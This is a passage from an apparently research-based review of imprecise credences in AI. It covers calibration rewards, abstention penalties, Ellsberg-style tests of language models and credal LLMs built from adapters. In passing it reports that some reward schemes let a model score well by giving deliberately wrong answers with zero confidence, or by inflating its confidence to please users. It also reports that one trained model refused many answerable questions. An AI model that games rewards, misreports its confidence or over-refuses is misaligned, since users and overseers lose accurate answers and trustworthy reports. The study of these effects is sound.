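The theorems by Bengs and colleagues cover two broad families of loss functions. One rewards only the average probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which encourages distributions that are too narrow. The other adds a penalty for narrowness, which encourages distributions that are too wide. Either way, the reported width depends partly on which loss the designer chose.

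Repeated outcomes would help, because learners that agree about one coin toss can still disagree about a series of tosses. A scorer who saw the series could reward each learner for an honest report. But many questions an AI system faces have only one outcome, and an agent with a credal set may have no weights to report.

Designers can also build imprecision into the system. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) constructs a credal set from the relative likelihood of candidate predictions, then chooses the act that minimizes a measure of severe losses over the whole set. The designers' construction determines how wide the set is, so the width doesn't depend on the model having an incentive to report it.

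### Sharpening without new evidence

Training can also change a model's beliefs about a question without giving it any relevant evidence. Builes and colleagues ask whether someone who cares only about accuracy could object to such a change, and their answer depends on which way the beliefs move.

One approach examines which guesses a belief permits when an agent must choose between claims, rather than using scoring rules. An agent with sharp credences must guess the claim it considers most likely. An agent with a credal set may make any guess unless every member of the set ranks some other guess higher.

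Suppose an agent has a sharp credence of 0.4 in rain and must guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. It has to guess heads. If it widened its credence to the range from 0.3 to 0.7, it could also guess rain, which is the worse guess judged by its current credence. Widening a sharp credence permits worse guesses like this one and never rules out a good one, so the agent has a reason to keep its credence sharp.

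An agent that starts with a range of credences and adopts a single credence from it gives up some permitted guesses and gains none. It didn't consider the remaining guesses any worse than the ones it gave up, so accuracy gives it no reason to refuse the change, but doesn't require it either. Under this argument, an agent with a range from 0.1 to 0.8 may move to any value in that range, endpoints included, or keep the whole range.

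If training nudged an agent's credences at random, a concern for accuracy would give it reason to resist only the nudges away from sharpness. But a maximin agent also has a practical reason to resist nudges toward sharpness. Builes and colleagues imagine someone choosing among three restaurants. Either A or B is amazing and the other is terrible, while C is certainly very good. A maximin agent with a wide range of credences about which of A and B is amazing chooses C. If it became confident in A without evidence, it might go there, which is a bad gamble by its present standards.

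### Predicting the next token

Language models get most of their initial training by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training scores the probability the model gave to the token that came next, using log loss, which machine-learning researchers call cross-entropy loss. The model has to give every possible token a single probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens gives the probability of the whole passage, so the model's outputs always define one probability function over texts.

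Pretraining affects more than a model's individual predictions, because the loss is lowest if the model also conditions on earlier text as a sharp agent with an accurate prior would. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to act as if it had sharp credences about text, whatever happens inside it. But predicting text is different from having beliefs about its subject. A model may give "yes" a probability of 0.45 after a question about H because 45% of writers would say yes, and this doesn't show that its own credence in H is 0.45, or that it has a credence in H at all.

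Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why this training should also make the probabilities calibrated, meaning they match actual frequencies. They consider taking all the passages to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiplying their probabilities by a factor s, and rescaling the rest so that the total stays 1. At s = 1, the loss changes at a rate equal to the gap between how often such passages occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training text. If there is a gap, a small change in s will lower the loss, so training should close it. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

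### Rewards for stated confidence

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the answers it produces. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

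If the answer has probability p of being right, the best q is p, and the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Without the reward for correctness, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. In tests reported in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models rewarded only by log loss or only by the Brier score were almost perfectly calibrated but answered correctly less than 1% of the time. Three other reward schemes kept accuracy between 63% and 72%. Log loss can still favor deliberate mistakes when the reward for correctness is added, because the loss has no upper limit. If a model's best answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193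 for giving that answer with honest confidence, and 0 for giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 62% compared with 63%. On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration errors were 0.21 and 0.46, respectively.

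This training lowered the model's stated confidences and also made them track more closely which answers were right. The chance that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.69. Lowering every confidence by the same rule could not have caused this rise, because it would have left their order unchanged. The model's reports had begun to reflect information about its own reliability.

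The training didn't give the model a single probability function. When the model gives several incompatible answers to one question, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. On the training task the totals were close to 1, but on unfamiliar tasks they were often higher. A model that bought bets at prices matching those confidences could suffer a sure loss, like the bettor who paid $0.40 for a ticket on each of three runners.

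Rewards can also change what a model reports without changing what it believes. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) proves that if a scored report brings some other benefit, the best report generally differs from the truthful one. Suppose a Brier-scored model also earns 0.1q for reporting probability q, because users like confident answers. If it believes the probability is p, its best report is p + 0.05, as long as that is below 1.

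Scoring a long task by one summary number causes a similar problem. In an example from *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an agent's true chance of success is 0.5 at the first step and becomes either 0.7 or 0.3 at the second. If the scorer applies the Brier score to the lower of the agent's two reports, the agent gets a better expected score by claiming certain success at the first step. If it honestly reported 0.5, the scorer would use that number even when the chance rose to 0.7.

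### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

A developer can reward caution without asking for a number at all. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs t and "I don't know" earns 0. An agent with a credence of c in its best answer expects c − t(1 − c) from giving it, so answering pays if:

c > t / (1 + t)

When wrong answers carry no penalty, even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. A penalty of 1 sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5, a penalty of 3 sets it at 0.75, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 0.9.

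A maximin agent whose credence in its best answer ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 answers only when the threshold is below 0.3. An agent with a sharp credence of 0.3 would do the same, so a refusal to answer doesn't show that an agent has imprecise credences. Builes and colleagues point out that the option to abstain also hides which answer an agent considers likelier. Someone asked to guess whether New York will have snow in July or in September would probably decline, without revealing that they consider September likelier.

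Yes-or-no questions with a penalty below 1 are more revealing. A sharp agent always has a credence of at least 0.5 in one of the two answers, so it always responds. Take a penalty of 0.8 and a maximin agent whose credence in "yes" runs from 0.3 to 0.6. Its lower expectation is −0.26 for "yes" and −0.08 for "no", so it abstains unless it can let a coin toss pick its answer. The coin toss has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1 whichever answer is true. Training on this score would favor the coin toss over abstaining, because the toss earns more on average. The agent would then act as if it had a sharp credence of 0.5, but it could still keep its full credal set.

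Penalties for wrong answers change how often models answer. In one case from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), raising the training penalty from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 48% to 8% and raised abstentions from 0% to 70%. But how often a model abstains also depends on what else the developer rewards. The model in *Abstain-R1* (2026) refused many more answerable questions when training didn't penalize those refusals.

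A fixed penalty teaches a model one threshold. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold in the question so that one model could adapt to different stakes, but an attempt to train a model this way failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training algorithm, which samples several answers to a question, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by how much the rewards vary. If half the answers are right and half wrong, the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the model can't learn to respond differently to the two penalties.

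He and colleagues removed this division and, as training went on, increasingly scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where large penalties would otherwise dominate. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which their 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% required at the highest threshold. The threshold in the prompt is not evidence about the question, so the model could respond to it without changing any belief about the answer.

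## Language models tested on unknown odds

Learning to predict text gives a language model one probability for every possible next token, but this doesn't determine how the model will bet. If capability pushes agents toward sharp credences, models should bet more like agents with sharp credences as they improve. Such a model, with no reason to favor either color, should value a bet on an urn of unknown composition as highly as the same bet on an urn that is half red and half black. It should switch from buying a bet to selling it at a single price. It should also rank any two options, keep that ranking when the wording changes, and never choose in cycles. If imprecision is stable, even a very capable model could still prefer known odds, and could buy a bet only below one price and sell it only above a higher one.

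### Fifty balls of unknown color

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on a version of Ellsberg's problem, including Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, and Olmo3 with 7 billion. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unstated mix. The model chose an urn and won a prize, such as $30, if the ball was red. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options.

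Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo3 looked neutral, but its choices mostly depended on the order of the options.

General caution doesn't explain this result. Tak and colleagues also tested choices between sure payments and gambles with stated odds. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, it took gambles worth slightly more than the sure payment and refused those worth slightly less. Its choices showed almost no distortion of the stated probabilities. So reasoning brought the model close to maximizing expected value when it knew the odds, but didn't make it neutral toward unknown odds.

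The researchers then tried to make the models sad, because sadness makes people less averse to unknown odds. Telling Qwen3-4B to act sad slightly strengthened its preference for the known urn. Adding a "sadness" vector to its activations weakened that preference, especially when the prize was large. The vector had a similar effect on the reasoning version of Olmo3, while Qwen3-8B behaved erratically. This is some evidence against stable rankings, but the steering also changed the models' choices when the odds were stated, so it reveals little about their credences in particular.

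### What changes with size and generation

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) looked for trends across twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. For each family, they compared an older model with a large and a small version of a newer one. They asked the models six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, drawn from a psychology literature that goes back to Ellsberg.

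The trends for preferences and beliefs were opposite. On preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer, which departs from expected utility, to one of six questions. The newer Claude 3 Haiku gave it to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power improve their statistical reasoning. If that is right, a more advanced model could be more accurate about probabilities and still choose less like an expected-utility maximizer. But the preference questions cover several human biases, so the combined results don't show how attitudes to unknown odds changed. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers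 only modestly more rational, and the other methods they tried to correct the biases were ineffective.

Odds can also be vague because someone states them in words. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested seven models on 35 pairs of lotteries, sampling each choice 256 times. They fitted the results with prospect theory, a model of human choice with separate parameters for risk attitude, loss aversion and the distortion of probabilities.

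Next, they found each model's numerical equivalents for 14 expressions such as "likely" and "doubtful". They offered the model a choice between a prize with a numerical chance and the same prize with a chance described in words, and looked for the numerical chance at which it chose each option half the time. Then they replaced the numbers in the original lotteries with expressions of matching probability.

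A model that treated each expression as a number should have made the same choices as before. Instead, the fitted parameters shifted, especially those for loss aversion and probability distortion. Larger models tended to be somewhat more stable. Qwen2.5-32B's parameters shifted less than those of smaller models such as Mistral-7B, but they still shifted. Prospect theory fitted two of the seven models poorly even with numerical odds. Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the open models and told the others not to calculate expected values, so their results describe quick responses.

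Wang and colleagues' method may also have hidden signs of imprecision. When two expressions described the two outcomes of a lottery, they rescaled the numerical equivalents to add up to 1. For example, if a model treated "highly likely" as 0.60 and "somewhat unlikely" as 0.25, rescaling would turn these into 0.71 and 0.29. This removes a shortfall that could be a sign of imprecision, because a maximin agent values each bet at its lowest probability, so its equivalents for an event and its opposite would add up to less than 1. The shortfall could also arise because the two expressions aren't exact opposites.

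Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. If option r has expected utility ηᵣ, the agent chooses it with probability:

P(r) = exp(αηᵣ) / Σ exp(αηₛ), summed over all available options s

The agent chooses at random if α is 0 and almost always picks the best option if α is very large. With two options worth 0.6 and 0.5, it picks the better one with probability 0.73 if α is 10 and 0.99 if α is 50.

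Helzner applied this to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns, and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Temperature had a detectable effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task.

Helzner doesn't present this as a test of ambiguity aversion, and a short calculation shows why it couldn't be one. Suppose an agent always chooses the known urn, whether it is betting on red or on black. The formula assumes a single credence b that a ball from the unknown urn is red. With a prize worth 1 unit of utility, it gives the known urn these probabilities:

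Bet on red: 1 / (1 + exp(−α(0.5 − b)))

Bet on black: 1 / (1 + exp(−α(b − 0.5)))

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the best fit sets both at 1/2. An agent that always prefers known odds would therefore look as if it were choosing at random. Helzner also finds that one can infer little about an agent's beliefs and utilities from realistic amounts of data, because different combinations of the two explain the same choices. Even a sharp agent's credences could therefore be hard to recover from its choices.

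### Why choosing the known urn proves little

An agent with a credence of 0.5 in red expects $15 from a $30 bet on either urn. If it always breaks the tie in favor of the urn with known odds, it loses nothing. Exploiters and competitors gain nothing from this, and training on average winnings would not remove it. Tak and colleagues required the models to choose one urn, so an indifferent model had to break the tie.

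They also offered bets only on red. Even a sharp agent would choose the known urn if it thought red was less likely than black in the unknown one, or if it suspected that someone had filled the unknown urn to make it lose.

The models may also have been repeating an answer from their training data. Ellsberg's problem is famous, and many texts explain that people prefer the urn with known odds. A model could learn that this answer usually follows the problem without having any credence about the balls.

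A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. In one example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned that it couldn't receive money, concluded it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

A stricter test would offer bets on both colors and raise the unknown urn's prize. The table shows what four agents would do if the known urn always paid $30. The two imprecise agents have credences in red that range from 0.3 to 0.7.

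| Agent | Equal prizes, bet on red | Equal prizes, bet on black | Chooses the unknown urn once its prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, 0.5 in red | Either urn | Either urn | $30 for both colors |
| Sharp, 0.3 in red | Known | Unknown | $50 for red, $21.43 for black |
| Imprecise, maximin rule | Known | Known | $50 for both colors |
| Imprecise, permissive rule | Either urn | Either urn | No fixed price between $21.43 and $50 |

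Raising the prize from $30 to $31 would show whether an agent was only breaking a tie. A sharp agent with a credence of 0.5 would now expect $15.50 from the unknown urn and switch to it. The maximin agent would not switch until the prize passed $50. A pessimistic sharp agent would also wait that long if it were betting on red, but it could be identified because it would prefer the unknown urn when betting on black. An agent following the permissive rule might choose either urn at both $30 and $31. It could escape detection only if, wherever the rule allowed either option, it chose as some sharp agent would.

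Testers should also ask the model for separate buying and selling prices. For a ticket that pays $30 if a ball from the unknown urn is red, the sharp agent with a credence of 0.5 would buy below $15 and sell above it. The maximin agent would buy below $9 and sell above $21. Both should give a single price of $15 for a ticket on the known urn, so it serves as a control. A model might give different buying and selling prices even for the known urn, so only a wider gap for the unknown urn would suggest imprecision.

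Each bet needs its own conversation, because an agent that held bets on both red and black for the same draw would be sure of $30 and no longer face unknown odds. The person who assigns the color must not know what is in the urn, so that the model has no reason to be suspicious of the offer. Replacing the urns with something less famous, such as two machines, one with a known failure rate and one with an unknown rate, would make it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer.

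Even a clear result would only rule out the agent having one fixed credence in red. An agent that follows the smooth ambiguity model, and so puts precise weights on its priors, would also have a switching price above $30 for both colors. Tak and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Helzner did not run this test, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

### Answers that fit no set of probabilities

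A model's answers may also be incoherent, in which case the model is neither sharp nor imprecise. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that predicting the next word leads to incoherence even if the model's predictions are reasonable.

Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| Hypothesis | Model's weight | A | B | A or B |
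|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A model that always outputs its most probable answer outputs 30% when asked how likely A is, and 40% when asked about B. For "A or B", hypotheses 2 and 3 both imply 30%, which gives that answer a probability of 0.6, so the model outputs 30% again.

If the model traded tickets that pay $100, at prices matching its answers, it would buy a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30. It would have to pay out on the third ticket whatever it won on the first two, so it would lose $40 in every case. No credal set could generate these prices, because no probability function gives A at least 0.3, B at least 0.4 and "A or B" at most 0.3.

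If the model had averaged the three hypotheses, it would have answered 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. It goes wrong by choosing the most popular number for each question separately.

Choices can form cycles for the same reason. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C (best to worst), and 0.2 each to B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6. Majority voting can produce the same cycle.

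Goldstein's argument assumes that the model answers each question in a separate conversation. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier answers of 30% for A and 40% for B are part of its input, so it can answer 70% for "A or B". Goldstein compares this to plan-based choice, because earlier answers constrain later ones. In a system that runs as many copies in separate conversations, one copy's answers wouldn't constrain another's in this way.

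The argument also requires the model to spread its probability over several numerical answers. Training after next-word prediction, which Goldstein sets aside, can affect whether it does. A model that learned to put nearly all its probability on the answer "21%" would avoid the loss. Training with a proper scoring rule encourages a model to give a single averaged answer like this, but the model that Damani and colleagues trained with such a rule still often gave incoherent confidences on unfamiliar tasks.

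Tak and colleagues tested directly for incoherence by asking each model to compare every pair within sets of three options and counting cyclic preferences. They also repeated questions with the order of the options reversed, and treated a changed answer as a failure of completeness. Models that reasoned before answering passed more of these tests and similar ones, while models that answered without reasoning often failed basic requirements. This is the clearest support in these experiments for the idea that capability makes models more coherent.

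But the completeness test measures consistency, not sharpness. An agent that can't rank two options would pass if it always took the same one, while a sharp agent that was exactly indifferent would fail if it took whichever option came first. Only slightly improving one of the options could distinguish the two agents.

The models' prices for ordinary goods were worse. Tak and colleagues asked each model for the highest price it would pay for items such as a mug or a notebook, and the lowest it would accept to sell them. Every model's selling price was lower than its buying price. Qwen3-4B's averages were $7.89 to buy and $5.17 to sell, so someone could sell it a typical item, buy the item back and keep $2.72.

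Imprecise agents show the opposite pattern, with a selling price above the buying price. Tak and colleagues suspected that the model treated selling as getting rid of something, so they described the item as a gift that somebody else wanted to buy. The selling price still stayed far below the buying price.

A trader who exploited the model in this way would create pressure to raise the selling price or lower the buying price. The loss would disappear once the two prices met, and it would not return if the selling price rose further and left a gap. This pressure therefore removes incoherence without favoring sharp credences over imprecise ones.

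### Models built to hold a set

Designers can build a credal set deliberately instead of waiting for one to emerge. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) built one from five adapters. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a language model whose original weights stay fixed. They trained each adapter with different settings and on a different random resample of the same data, so that the adapters would disagree where the data left room for disagreement.

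Each adapter gives every candidate answer a probability. The credal set contains all weighted averages of the five distributions, so an answer's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest that any adapter gives it. The system then applies a rule known as interval dominance:

Keep answer a if U(a) ≥ the largest L(b) over all answers b

Here L and U are the lower and upper probabilities. If only one answer remains, the system returns it, and otherwise it returns all the remaining answers.

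Suppose the five adapters give these probabilities to a multiple-choice question:

| Answer | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Adapter 4 | Adapter 5 | Lower to upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| d | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.05 |

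The largest lower probability is 0.40, for a. The upper probability of b is higher than this, at 0.45, but those of c and d are not, so the system returns a and b. A system that averaged the adapters would assign 0.50 to a and 0.31 to b, and would answer a. If adapter 3 instead assigned 0.50 to a and 0.35 to b, the lower probability of a would rise to 0.45, above every other answer's upper probability, and the credal system would return only a.

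Interval dominance is more cautious than the permissive rule. Suppose there are only two adapters. The first gives answer *a* a probability of 0.60 and answer *b* 0.40, and the second gives *a* 0.38 and *b* 0.35. Both give *a* the higher probability, so the permissive rule would select it. Interval dominance keeps both answers because it compares the highest probability for *b* (0.40) with the lowest for *a* (0.38), even though these figures come from different adapters.

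Free-form answers need another step because adapters may favor different wordings of the same answer. The system generates complete answers, groups those that every adapter classifies as equivalent, and adds up their probabilities. Suppose one adapter gives "Paris" 0.60 and "It is Paris" 0.20, while another gives them 0.20 and 0.65. Neither wording is more probable under both adapters, but the meaning they share has a lower probability of 0.80, the smaller of the two adapters' totals. The system also adds any probability on answers it never generated to the upper probability of every meaning, so an incomplete search makes it more cautious.

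### What keeping the set adds

Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, it gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct.

The important comparison is with the same five adapters averaged into one distribution. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The first three rows give each method's accuracy on the 80% of questions where its confidence was highest. The last two give the chance that a method's confidence was lower for a question with the wrong passage attached than for one with the right passage. For the first two methods, these two rows use the better of two confidence measures. A value of 0.5 in these rows is no better than guessing.

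| Test | Original model | Averaged adapters | Credal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CoQA | 79.5% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy, TriviaQA with passage | 71.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy, TriviaQA without passage | 73.5% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Spotting a wrong passage, CoQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Spotting a wrong passage, TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from training five adapters, and averaging them keeps most of that gain. The credal set helps more when the evidence is bad. A wrong passage tends to make the adapters disagree, and an average can look the same whether every adapter spreads its probability across the answers or each puts most of it on a different one. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, a disagreement measure computed from the same adapters detected altered inputs better than the credal bounds did.

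The set also determines when the system answers, so the system needs no confidence threshold. The Gemma system committed on 47.6% of CoQA questions when given correct passages and 3.6% when given wrong ones. When the researchers gave the averaged adapters a threshold that produced the same rate on correct passages, the adapters answered more than twice as many questions with wrong passages. The set is useful if someone can act on a short list or an abstention, but averaging does almost as well if a user needs one answer to every question.

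Agreement among the adapters doesn't guarantee good evidence. The Gemma adapters committed to a response on 97% of harmful requests, always a refusal, and on 38% of harmless ones. Manchingal and colleagues attribute this to earlier safety training, which all five adapters inherit from the underlying model. If that model had learned a falsehood just as thoroughly, the adapters could agree on it too.

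The width of the set also depends on the designers' choices. Adding an adapter can widen the range of probabilities for an answer but never narrow it, and different training settings would give a different range. So the lower and upper probabilities show how much an answer's probability varies with those choices, which may not match how much uncertainty the evidence warrants.

Researchers have also used "credal set" more loosely. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) uses the term for sets whose points are scores for how varied a group of stories is in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. Such a set can show whether a model's writing is as varied as people's, but it doesn't give lower and upper prices for a bet.

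### Whether the set would survive more training

A network can also learn to produce imprecise predictions directly. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) developed networks that assign weight to sets of answers as well as to single ones. If such a network puts 0.5 on "cat", 0.2 on "dog" and 0.3 on "cat or dog", without dividing the 0.3 between them, the probability of "cat" ranges from 0.5 to 0.8.

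Ten possible answers give 1,013 sets of two or more, so the network uses only a small selection of them. The language-model version is imprecise internally, but it converts the weights into a single distribution before it chooses each token, so its next-token predictions are still sharp. If it divides the shared weight equally, "cat" gets 0.65.

Training could remove even the internal imprecision. A network's belief in a set is the total weight it places on that set and its subsets. Suppose training scores each of these beliefs separately with a strictly proper rule, and the true chance of "cat" is 0.65 and of "dog" 0.35. The best beliefs are then 0.65 in "cat" and 0.35 in "dog", which add up to 1 and leave no weight for "cat or dog". Any remaining imprecision would come from limited data or imperfect training, because precise probabilities get the best expected score under such a rule.

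Manchingal and colleagues' adapters are under a different pressure, because a developer who cares about log loss has a reason to average their probabilities. Suppose two adapters give the correct answer probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Their log losses are 1.61 and 0.22, which average 0.92. If the developer averages the probabilities first, the loss is only 0.69. The loss from the averaged probability is never higher than the adapters' average loss. The developer could then train a single model to imitate the average, which would take less compute than running five adapters but would discard the information about how much they disagree.

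The experiments on credal language models don't test this pressure, because the code keeps the adapters separate and applies the decision rule after training. To find out whether imprecision persists, researchers could continue training all five adapters on the quality of their joint decisions, with a reward for justified abstention. They could then check whether the adapters still disagreed about questions the training data left open.
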